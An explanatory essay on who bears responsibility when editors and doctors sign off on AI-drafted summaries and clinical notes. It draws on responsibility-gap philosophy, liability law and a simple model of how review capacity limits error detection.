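# Who answers for AI-drafted work when fewer people review and sign it

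## What it means to sign off on a machine's draft

When a named person signs off on a draft, they approve it and make it an organisation's published or official text. An editor signs off on an article, a doctor on a consultation note, a lawyer on a court filing. Until recently, the signer had usually written the text or knew who had. Large language models, programs that generate text using patterns learned from existing text, now write many of these drafts, and the signer may have written none of the words. If the text is wrong, somebody has to answer for it, and the signer is the person named on it.

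The practice is already common. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025 through Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, which flagged 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. The detector can be wrong, and its flags don't show how closely an editor read an article. In medicine the main tool is the AI scribe (or ambient scribe), software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 73% of American hospitals used such software in 2025. A hospital can count as a user even if only some of its doctors use the software. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026),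 only 28% of doctors reported using AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes.

### From source to signature

A model turns source material, such as an interview or a finished news story, into a draft. Someone reviews the draft, someone signs off on it, and the organisation publishes or files it. Sometimes someone later finds an error.

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes how software drafts a doctor's note. A microphone records the consultation, speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a language model turns the transcript into a note, which the doctor reads, corrects and signs. In dictation, by contrast, the doctor speaks the note itself. Each program works only from the previous one's output, so early mistakes carry forward. If the software attributes the doctor's question to the patient, the note can list a symptom the patient never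 mentioned and still read smoothly. Kuhn thinks this smoothness is part of the problem, because a note that sounds as if a clinician wrote it may discourage scrutiny. The wider tendency to accept a machine's output and look less for evidence against it is called automation bias.

Newsrooms arrange the stages of review differently. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes two Norwegian papers. At VG, the country's largest, a model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of roughly 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six across all the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks them, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. At the regional daily Bergens Tidende, the model writes a short version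 of a finished story, which the story's reporter checks before an editor looks at it.

The paper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write the short version by hand. Nobody timed it, and Trattner discloses that the paper helps to fund his research centre. His explanation is still plausible. The reporter has just written the story and knows what a correct summary would contain, whereas a colleague who hadn't read it would have to do so first. How long a check takes, and probably how much it finds, depends on how well the checker already knows the source.

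Review and sign-off are separate acts, but they are easy to treat as one because they often happen in one sitting and with one click. A publishing system can log an approval even if nobody has read the draft. Nominal review is review that someone has logged as done but that was too brief or shallow to find most errors.

An error that remains after sign-off is an escaped error. Often an outsider finds it, such as the man misquoted in the article or the next doctor to open the file. Some errors also become easier to prove with time. Kuhn points out that recordings, transcripts and earlier drafts may survive on a vendor's or hospital's servers and turn up in litigation, so a lawyer may be able to check the signed note against records of a conversation that the signer had only remembered.

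### The people who used to stand in between

Several people used to handle a text between its first draft and its signature. A sub-editor (in America, a copy editor) read the reporter's copy for sense, style and legal risk, and a fact-checker compared its claims with the sources. In hospitals, a medical transcriptionist typed up or corrected what the doctor had dictated. In law firms, a junior associate drafted the brief or looked up the cited cases before a partner signed. Catching errors was only part of most of these jobs, but the people doing them caught many.

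The German weekly *Der Spiegel* probably had the largest fact-checking operation in journalism. Its checking and research department had about eighty full-time posts when two of its staff explained the system in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Inside the World's Largest Fact Checking Operation* (2010). The checkers specialised by subject, and the one for medical stories had worked as a doctor. They helped authors with research early in the week and checked the finished articles at the end, when, as one of them put it, the relationship turned adversarial. The most important rule was that nobody checked his own writing. The head of the department told Digiday that a University of Hamburg paper from 2008 had counted 1,153 corrections by his staff in a single issue. Many were presumably small, but an editor who signed off on that issue was approving a text that other people had already corrected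 more than a thousand times.

In medicine, errors have been measured at every stage from the machine's draft to the signed note. In *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) studied 217 notes that doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. They compared three versions of each note with the original audio: the software's transcript, the transcriptionist's correction, and the note the doctor signed. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care.

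| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 7.4 | 138 of 217 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 32 of 217 |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 17 of 217 |

These counts give a rough detection rate, the share of faulty drafts whose fault a reviewer finds. Transcriptionists cleared 106 of the 138 faulty notes, or 77%. Doctors cleared 15 of the remaining 32, or 47%, although they had dictated the notes themselves. The lower rate doesn't mean doctors are worse readers, because transcriptionists had already missed the errors that reached them, and a doctor who trusts the transcriptionist may well read faster. The figures do show that most of the correcting happened before the signer saw the text.

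In one of the errors, a doctor dictated an order for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed. The software dropped "as needed", the transcriptionist did not restore it, and the doctor signed an order for a dose every four hours. An omission like this leaves the reader no wrong word to notice. Omissions matter even more with AI scribes. In a simulated test of five scribe products that Kuhn cites, they made up about three-quarters of all errors. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2016, so the old error rates are not a reliable guide to current tools. But in the process Kuhn describes, the draft goes straight from the software to the clinician, without a transcriptionist in between.

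### Four things a signature can carry

Suppose a reporter files a long story about a town council's vote to close a library, and a model condenses it into three bullet points to run at the top of the page. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that an average of 20% of respondents across nine countries had seen such a summary in the past week. The last bullet point quotes the council leader as saying that "nobody uses the place anyway". The leader said nothing like this, and the quotation is not in the reporter's story. An editor approves the summary, and the leader calls the next morning.

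Most people would say that the editor is responsible, but the word has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates them using a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. One meaning, role responsibility, applies before anything has gone wrong. It is the set of tasks and duties that come with a job, and here it includes the editor's duty to check what she approves. This duty does not settle what she is responsible for afterwards. Cane's *Role Responsibility* further divides Hart's idea of responsibility after the fact into attribution, accountability and liability. For a signature, it is useful to distinguish four things.

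Causal responsibility is the easiest to establish. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the result. The editor's approval meets this test because the summary would not have run without it. The model's output also meets it, as does someone's decision to connect the model to the publishing system. The test does not rank these causes, and contributing to the result does not by itself make anyone guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* also distinguishes causing an outcome from being morally responsible for it.

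Porter and colleagues hold that the editor is morally responsible for the quotation only if she also had control and knowledge. This means that she acted voluntarily and without undue pressure, was not acting in ignorance, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. To deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a standard that others could reasonably expect of her. She easily meets these conditions if the reporter's story was open on her screen and she had ten minutes to spare. It is far from clear that she does if she had eighty summaries to clear before lunch and no link to the original stories. Nobody can sensibly blame the model, since on the standard view, which Porter and colleagues share, software is not a moral agent.

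Accountability is the duty to explain and answer for a result, whether or not one is liable for it. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum: the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For the library story, the forum might be the council leader, the paper's readers, the editor-in-chief or a press regulator. The editor can owe them an explanation even if she did nothing blameworthy. Her explanation may be limited, though, because she can say why she approved the summary but probably not why the model produced that sentence.

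Liability is the legal duty to pay or to accept a penalty for a harm. The paper may face a defamation claim if the quotation damages the council leader's reputation, but there may be nothing to claim for if the quotation is false but harmless. The person at fault may not be the one who pays, because under vicarious liability an employer pays for wrongs that an employee commits at work. In publishing law, the person or company that answers for what a publication prints also has editorial responsibility. So the editor could be to blame and pay nothing, while her employer pays for a mistake that no manager knew about.

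A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) raised this problem for machines that learn and argued that traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot close the gap.

A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2016) named the idea after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike the car part, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology.

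### More drafts and fewer signers

How much time an editor can spend on each draft depends on how many drafts there are and how many people can sign them, and both have been changing. The number of drafts can rise quickly because a model produces each one in seconds. Job cuts can reduce the number of people able to sign. McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, cut more than 90 union jobs across 17 papers, according to the Dallas Express's *As America's Newsrooms Shrink, Who's Reporting The News?* (2026). Together, these changes put pressure on review capacity, the reviewer time available in a given period for checking work at the depth it requires.

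Employers were cutting checkers long before language models existed. *Time* magazine reduced its fact-checking in the 1990s, and within months its chief of reporters conceded that there had been bad errors the old system would have stopped. She called the decision "entirely budgetary", according to the journalism institute Poynter (2012). At *Newsweek*, which had also cut back its checking, a copy editor working on two articles at once introduced a mistake that the editor-in-chief had to apologise for.

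The signer seldom controls either number. The employer usually buys the software, decides which texts it will draft and sets the headcount, though a doctor who owns her practice is an exception. Some evidence suggests that the people who sign have little say. The consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA surveyed 448 people in newsrooms across 86 countries and concluded that the direction for AI is too often set outside the newsroom (Mayhew, 2026, *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*). In the same survey, 61% of newsrooms offered no formal training in new skills. Mayhew's article is partner content for FT Strategies, which sells advice to publishers and so has an interest in the diagnosis. Among doctors surveyed by the American Medical Association, 85% wanted to be consulted about the adoption of AI in their practice or to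 be responsible for it, but the figure doesn't show how many of them are.

An employer's demands affect what duties a signer can fairly be given. Porter and colleagues set four conditions for giving someone a duty: it should be clear, it should suit the context, the person must be able to carry it out in practice, and it should not conflict with the person's other duties. They give the example of expecting a human to safely take back control of a self-driving car in under ten seconds, which fails these conditions. An editor is in much the same position if her employer requires her to check every summary against its story but sets a daily quota that leaves her twenty seconds for each.

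## Two accounts of what goes wrong: nobody responsible, or the wrong person

Reviewers will miss some errors however many minutes an employer allows for each draft. Two well-known accounts describe what then happens to responsibility. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argued that with some machines, nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Elish, an anthropologist, studied accidents to which many people had contributed and found that the blame fell on whoever was nearest the controls. Both arguments need some adjustment to fit an editor approving a summary, because neither was about text.

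### When nobody is in control

According to Matthias, whoever switches on an ordinary machine accepts responsibility for the result, because they know from the operating manual what the machine will do. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. In his example, someone who burns his house down with a candle is himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault.

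Machines that learn upset this division. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine that goes on learning while in use comes to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control.
3. So neither of them is responsible for that behaviour.
4. Society will not give these machines up, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
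5. So there will be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

Suppose a lift in an office tower learns to adapt to the building's traffic, and one day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can prove that the learning method shortens waiting times overall. Matthias argues that this doesn't settle who is responsible, because a good average doesn't rule out a particular error. Similarly, if a vendor promises that 98% of its summaries are accurate, an editor still doesn't know which ones to distrust.

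The models that draft summaries and clinical notes mostly do not learn on the job in this way, because their developers train them and fix their parameters before release. The second premise still holds in a weaker form, because nobody can predict what a neural network will write by inspecting it. A bigger difference is that a lift moves by itself, whereas a draft has no effect until someone approves it. The editor in the library example did not need to predict that the model would invent a quotation from the council leader, because she only had to check the quotation already on her screen.

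In a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images, Matthias considered what he called the "trivial solution" of having a human expert verify every diagnosis and take responsibility for it. He rejected it because the software was for places that have no expert, and because nobody would need the machines if each could have an expert beside it.

That is only half right for drafting. Checking a text usually takes less time than writing it, so a newsroom can pay someone to check and still save money. But the saving shrinks as the checking improves. At a normal reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the editor needs five minutes just to read a 1,200-word story about the library, before comparing it with the bullet points. If she has three minutes per draft, part of her employer's saving comes from skipping some of the check that would justify holding her responsible.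 Matthias allows for this too, since he counts cost among the reasons why supervision can be impossible. But somebody decided how much time she would get, which makes it much harder to conclude that nobody is responsible.

### The person nearest the controls

On 28 March 1979, workers at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system while trying to clear a clogged pipe. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators wrongly concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming human error, and a presidential commission later wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

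Elish does not deny that the operators made mistakes, but she points out that the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The clogging had also caused trouble for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

Her next case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the junior pilots pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift. He should have pushed it down. But the angle became so extreme that the computer treated the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action triggered the alarm. American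 news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish notes that under American certification rules, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. A separate regulation makes the pilot in command responsible for the whole flight. So when an accident arises from how the pilot and autopilot interact, only the pilot can officially have failed. She noticed a similar arrangement in a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the software would choose when to change lanes and the driver would "sign off" on the manoeuvre by pressing the indicator.

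The self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 is a messier case. The software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the car drove itself. Uber had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one the previous autumn. The safety driver was looking down, and police later concluded she had probably been streaming a television show. Within days, the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and raised the possibility of seeking charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. They charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

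Operators do not always get the blame. In the mid-1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six accidents, and patients sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests two reasons why the technicians escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the machine. The technicians also had no way of knowing that anything was wrong, because the display indicated that the machine had not delivered the dose. An editor who approves a false summary has neither protection. The complaint may arrive the next morning, and the false sentence was in front of her in plain English, so readers may wonder how she missed it.

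Elish chose a handful of accidents to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often this happens, and she was writing about press coverage and public opinion rather than court judgments. The safety driver was also partly at fault if she really was watching television. She would still be a moral crumple zone, because she takes a much larger share of the blame than she had of the control.

### No one and the wrong one at once

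Matthias and Elish can both be right about the same accident, because Matthias is writing about who deserves blame and Elish about who gets it. Even when nobody deserves the blame, people may still want to blame someone, and the operator is the easiest to find. The two accounts seem to contradict each other because blame can't be diverted from the right person if there is no such person. Elish clearly thinks there often is one, and that designers, managers and regulators get too little blame when everyone looks at the operator.

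Suppose the newspaper gives the editor a formal warning for the invented quotation. The year before, one manager had bought the summary tool, another had cut the desk from six editors to two, and a third had set a target of 150 summaries a shift, or three minutes each. Each manager can truthfully say that their own decision would have done little harm without the other two. Nobody asks them about the library story, because none of them worked on it. The editor takes the blame for a sentence she had little chance to check, and nobody answers for the staffing.

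The staffing decision is probably not a responsibility gap in the strict sense. If one of the managers could have worked out that three minutes was too short, that manager was careless, and the only thing missing is someone to ask the question. A true gap would require all of the managers to have acted reasonably on what they knew. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it can happen in any large organisation, with or without learning machines.

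### Four gaps at one desk

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that Matthias identified only one kind of gap. They call it the culpability gap, where harm occurs but it would be unfair to blame anyone. The editor who had three minutes for a five-minute check may have a good excuse, but whoever set the target probably does not.

A moral accountability gap is a loss of people's ability to explain themselves to one another, whether or not anyone is accused of anything. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who cannot tell a patient why the software reached a diagnosis. Similarly, the editor cannot tell the council leader where the quotation came from. Doubling her time would not help her answer, though more time might have stopped her approving the quotation.

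The public accountability gap concerns officials, who owe citizens an explanation of what they do. A benefits office, for example, might well use a model to draft decision letters. A caseworker with three minutes for each letter could then sign one that contains a wrong figure. If the claimant asks why the figure is wrong, the caseworker may not know, and the person who does may work for a contractor with no duty to tell anyone. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes private contractors who could not or would not explain failures in the welfare systems of some American states.

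Their remaining gap, in active responsibility, exists before anything has gone wrong. It arises when the people who build or use a system do not realise that preventing harm is their job, or realise it but lack the ability or motivation to do it. One editor may not check for mistakes because she believes a second model has already caught them. Another may know that the checking falls to her but see the queue grow every time she opens an original story. Of the four gaps, this seems the most likely on an overloaded desk. It is also the easiest to find early, because a manager can ask the editors what they think they are checking for.

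### Control that means something

As a remedy, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio had worked out with the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven. It is not enough, on this version, that a person could have pressed a button. Two conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people, software and rules:

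- **Tracking.** The arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts.
- **Tracing.** At least one person in the chain of design and use understands what the system can and cannot do, knows that others may rightly hold her responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

In the Uber case, the criminal process treated the safety driver as the person in control because the car would have responded if she had braked. Tracking brings in the company, which wanted to test unfinished software on public roads, and the Arizona authorities, who wanted to attract technology firms. The car's presence on that road reflected both aims, so Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think some of the blame belongs to the company and the authorities too.

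A desk that gives every draft three minutes fairly clearly fails the tracking condition. The newspaper employs an editor to ensure accuracy, which requires more time on a damaging quotation than on a weather summary. If both get three minutes, the desk is responding to the length of the queue rather than to the need for accuracy.

Tracing is less straightforward. The editor knows that people will hold her responsible, but she may not know how often the model invents quotations. The product manager who ran the tests knows, but she never sees the summaries and doesn't think of them as hers. Together they have what tracing requires of one person. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a similar split in automated driving, where the designers may have the skill to prevent accidents but lack the motivation, while the drivers are motivated but lack the skill. They warn that this can lead to impunity,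 when an avoidable accident leaves nobody whom it would be fair to blame, or to scapegoating, when somebody takes the blame without having had a fair chance to prevent the accident. These are close to Matthias's problem and Elish's, and a badly divided job can produce either.

The conditions are vague about how much a person must understand, which is where an employer would want guidance. And since tracing requires only one suitable person, a newspaper might claim to satisfy it by appointing a head of AI standards who never reads a summary.

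### Doubts about the gap

Some philosophers think the worry about gaps is a mistake. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard rejects the assumption that technology creates one and regards moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new technologies. This is plausible for the library story. Whoever was to blame, the council leader can demand an explanation, a correction and a change of procedure, and the paper can provide them. But this only shows that people can make such demands, and the managers in the example got away with it because nobody did.

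Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, makes a more precise objection. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not have predicted what it would do, but she is still obviously to blame because she was careless. So there is no responsibility gap where somebody was careless or malicious. People who believe in such gaps therefore have to describe a case in which everyone took proper care and the machine's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible. Königs thinks they have not made clear when this happens.

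He also doubts that such gaps would do much damage, though the usual fear is that people who face no blame will stop being careful. If the gaps never cover careless people, those people still face blame and so still have an incentive to be careful.

For AI drafts, Königs seems to be mostly right: when a false summary gets through, somebody has probably been careless. But carelessness presupposes a standard of care, and here there hardly is one. It is unclear how long a responsible editor should spend on three bullet points, or how many summaries a responsible manager should expect her to clear in a day. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise this problem against two other sceptics, Simpson and Müller, who observe that bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being at fault and that society accepts this. Society can accept it because there are established standards for building bridges, and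 the dispute is about whether anyone can set comparable ones for AI. Königs also leaves out the problem of many hands, of which staffing decisions are a good example.

Danaher accepts that responsibility gaps exist and argues, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, that some of them are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important, as might be the case when deciding which of two patients gets the last intensive-care bed. If a machine makes the choice, no person has to bear the burden of it. This argument has little application to drafting. Whether the council leader said the words is a question of fact, and answering it involves no tragic choice. Sign-off would also remove the benefit, because it keeps a person's name on the result.

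### She signed it

Many editors and doctors would find this discussion overcomplicated. They would say that a professional who signs a text accepts responsibility for it, whoever or whatever wrote it, and that she should not sign it if she hasn't checked it properly.

This view is appealing because readers and patients rely on signatures and cannot inspect the working conditions behind each one. It also fits how assertions work. Löhr argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that an assertion always creates a commitment to other people, and that a chatbot's assertions leave it unclear who holds that commitment. A signature seems to be the natural solution, since it identifies a person who holds it.

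Agreeing to take the blame can create a duty to answer for what goes wrong, but it does not make anyone blameworthy. If an employee announces in January that she will take the blame for whatever goes wrong in the building this year, and the boiler bursts in March, she has still done nothing wrong. Kiener (2025) defends a duty to answer of this kind, which he calls strict moral answerability, and argues that people may be able to create it by taking responsibility. On this view, the editor's signature is enough to make her owe the council leader an explanation, but not to make her deserve a formal warning.

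For an editor's acceptance of responsibility to mean something, she must also have been able to refuse to sign, take longer, or look at the sources. Matthias's operator accepts responsibility by switching on a machine with a manual that describes what it will do, but an editor has no such manual for a language model.

Being able to refuse has to mean being able to refuse a particular draft. An editor's freedom to resign counts for little, although professions differ. Doctors and lawyers have duties to patients and courts that override an employer's instructions, so it is fair to expect more resistance from them than from a junior sub-editor on a temporary contract. Whether an editor can take longer depends less on the written policy than on what happens in practice. If she spends fifteen minutes on one summary and a manager complains about her numbers that evening, she was not really free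 to slow down.

Access to the sources probably matters most. An editor without the reporter's story can judge little more than whether the quotation sounds like the council leader, even if she has a whole afternoon. With the story open, she can search for the quoted words and find in ten seconds that they are not there. Three minutes was therefore enough to catch this error, and if she had the story and didn't look, the warning was fair. An omission would be harder to catch, because she can't search for something she doesn't know is missing and may have to read all 1,200 words to find it.

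An editor who was free to refuse, slow down and check but skimmed anyway is responsible for what she let through, and it would be wrong to call her a moral crumple zone. If she could do none of these things, her signature shows little more than that she was at work.

### Liability sinks and oversight on paper

Whether the acceptance was real may matter less in law. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, compare the clinician to a heat sink, the part that draws unwanted heat out of a machine. A liability sink is a person who bears the legal liability for a system's recommendations but has little influence over them. Their example is software that recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin. The doctor can follow the recommendation or make her own decision, but she may not know that the software is less accurate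 for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. Guidance from the National Health Service in England nevertheless requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision, and warns that she may be legally accountable for it.

The doctor is also the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the software company under product liability law has to identify and prove a defect, which requires expensive experts. The relevant British statute dates from 1987 and appears not to cover software that comes without hardware. A negligence claim against the doctor takes less evidence, and her employer is vicariously liable and has the money to pay. Lawton and colleagues stress that the employer is vicariously liable only if the doctor herself was at fault. The hospital therefore pays the damages, but the finding of negligence is against her.

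Suppliers can protect themselves further by contract. The Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026) reports that the Medical Protection Society, which supports 16,000 healthcare professionals in Ireland, has complained that AI providers sometimes limit or exclude responsibility for how their systems perform. In *Closing the AI Liability Gap* (June 2026), Medical Protection extends its concern about liability to AI scribes.

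These warnings come from people with a stake in the outcome. Medical Protection speaks for doctors, and Lawton, who runs clinical AI at a hospital trust, declares himself "a potential liability sink" in his statement of interests. The warnings are also predictions about how courts will rule. Scribes fit the description less well than treatment software does, because a doctor who signs a scribe's note took part in the conversation it records and can check the note against her own memory until that memory fades.

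Ben Green doubts that rules putting a person at the end of the process protect anyone, though that is usually their purpose. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 such policies and identifies two problems. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the staff who operate them. Green would put the burden of proof on agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed, and the public could review its case.

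Green was writing about governments, and many of the algorithms he discusses make predictions, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. A summary is easier to oversee than a risk score because an editor can compare it with the story it summarizes. But a newspaper that assures readers that a person approves every AI-drafted summary is making the kind of promise Green distrusts. It could easily test that promise by planting false quotations in fifty summaries, giving the editors their usual three minutes for each, and counting how many they approve.

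## How error detection changes when drafts multiply and reviewers do not

A test with planted quotations measures the detection rate only at the current workload. The rate would drop if the newspaper cut the desk's staff again or doubled the number of summaries. Two papers from 2026 provide most of the arithmetic for estimating the size of the drop.

### Volume, time and capacity

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, starts from a condition that has to hold if review is to be more than nominal:

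V × L ≤ C

V is the number of drafts that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each draft needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available in that period. If V is 200 summaries a day and L is 7.5 minutes, review takes 1,500 minutes a day, which five editors can cover if each has 300 minutes for checking. With fewer editors or more summaries, the desk must either leave some drafts unread or read every draft too quickly, and the detection rate falls either way.

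If V is the number of drafts, p the share that are faulty and d the detection rate, the editors find Vpd faulty drafts and miss Vp(1 − d). Naito points out that an institution observes only the first number and adjusts its behaviour to it. The second stays unknown unless an outsider complains.

Naito describes the inequality as an uncalibrated hypothesis and gives no figure for how fast d falls once the desk is over capacity. Finding that rate requires a curve relating detection to time.

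### One desk, three workloads

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, takes such a curve from the search theory that the US Navy developed in the 1940s. It describes someone who looks steadily for a thing without knowing where it is. However long she has already looked without success, her chance of finding it in the next minute stays the same. The chance that she finds a fault within t minutes is then

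s(t) = 1 − e^(−t/κ)

where κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. (Lijo writes V for the checking minutes, which would clash with Naito's volume.) If κ is five minutes, a five-minute check finds 63% of faults and a ten-minute check 86%.

In this invented example, a desk receives 200 drafts a day, 5% of them faulty. κ is five minutes, each editor has 300 minutes a day for checking, and every draft gets the same amount of checking time.

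| Desk | Minutes per draft | Faulty drafts | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five editors, 200 drafts | 7.5 | 10 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Two editors, 200 drafts | 3 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Two editors, 400 drafts | 1.5 | 20 | 5.2 | 14.8 |

Cutting the desk from five editors to two multiplies the number of errors the editors miss by about two and a half. Doubling the number of drafts then nearly triples that figure, because the editors have twice as many errors to find and half as much time to look for each.

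In that last step, the number of errors caught rises from 4.5 a day to 5.2. A manager who counts corrections would see two editors handling twice the work and catching more errors, while nearly fifteen faulty summaries a day reach readers. Two editors working at this rate can never catch more than six errors a day, however many drafts arrive, so almost every additional faulty draft gets through.

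A more accurate model helps less if its owner uses it to produce more drafts. If the error rate halves to 2.5% but the number of drafts doubles to 400, the two editors still face ten faults but have half as much time for each draft, so they miss 7.4 faults instead of 5.5.

The curve probably overstates what a very short check can find. An editor who needs five minutes to read the reporter's story will not find 26% of the faults in ninety seconds unless they are faults she can search for. Lijo also tries a curve on which detection starts slowly and then speeds up. With the time scale still at five minutes, the two editors would catch 3.0 faults among 200 drafts and only 1.7 among 400, and the escaped errors would rise from 7.0 to 18.3. So escaped errors rise under both curves, while the misleading improvement in the number caught appears only under the first. A manager could misread the second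 result too, by taking the fall in corrections to mean that the drafts had improved.

### How long a check is worth making

No desk should check forever, and Lijo works out when to stop. Let c be the time it takes to deal with an error after it has escaped, and R the time it takes to repair one that the editor finds. Each fault she finds saves c − R minutes. The longer she has looked, the less likely the next minute is to turn one up, and she should stop when the expected saving from another minute falls below a minute. That gives a best checking time of

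t* = κ ln(p/p†), where p† = κ/(c − R)

and p† is the error rate below which checking does not pay at all. In Lijo's example κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to unwind. The threshold is then about 0.85%.

At those costs the illustrative desk, with its 5% error rate, should spend 8.9 minutes on each draft, which would take six editors. Three minutes would be the right review time only if an escaped error cost a little over three hours, so a newspaper that settles on three minutes is acting as though it does, whether or not anyone there has thought about it. Part of the real cost also falls on people outside the newspaper, such as the council leader who spends a week denying a quotation, so the employer's own accounts will tend to understate c.

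Lijo's more surprising result is that, as long as the model's error rate stays above the threshold, an editor who checks for the best length of time lets errors through at the rate p†, however accurate the drafts are. She spends less time checking better drafts, which exactly cancels out the gain in accuracy. If the model's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, the best check shortens from 8.9 minutes to 4.3, and 1.7 faulty drafts a day still escape, but the work needs three editors instead of six.

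This is the best argument for cutting a review desk, and it is a good one if its conditions hold. The cancellation is exact only if the curve is exponential, and somebody must have established that the error rate fell. Proving a low error rate takes a lot of checking, at the point where an employer would like to stop checking altogether. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%, the desk would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

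### Faster and worse

An editor doesn't know the true error rate, so she relies on her estimate of it. If she thinks the drafts are better than they are, she checks less, finishes sooner and lets more errors through. Lijo calls this "faster and worse" and shows that it holds for any detection curve, at least in the weak sense that over-trust never makes the editor slower or more accurate.

At the desk with a 5% error rate, an editor who believes the rate is 1% spends under a minute on each draft instead of nearly nine. She saves about eight minutes, including the time for repairs she no longer makes. But five times as many errors escape, and dealing with the extra ones takes an average of twenty minutes per draft. Underestimating the error rate by a factor of five therefore loses twelve minutes per draft overall. Overestimating it by the same factor would lose only four, so an editor who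 is unsure of the rate does better to assume it is high.

The saving shows up in her figures the same day, whereas the loss arrives later and often in somebody else's working hours.

Overloading editors can itself lead their manager to trust the model too much. The two editors with 400 drafts find faults in 5.2 of them, or 1.3%. If their manager takes that for the model's error rate, Lijo's formula gives a checking time of about two minutes per draft. The editors have one and a half minutes, so the desk looks only slightly understaffed, but at the true error rate each draft needs nearly nine minutes. The manager could discover the difference only through an audit that doesn't depend on the same hurried reading.

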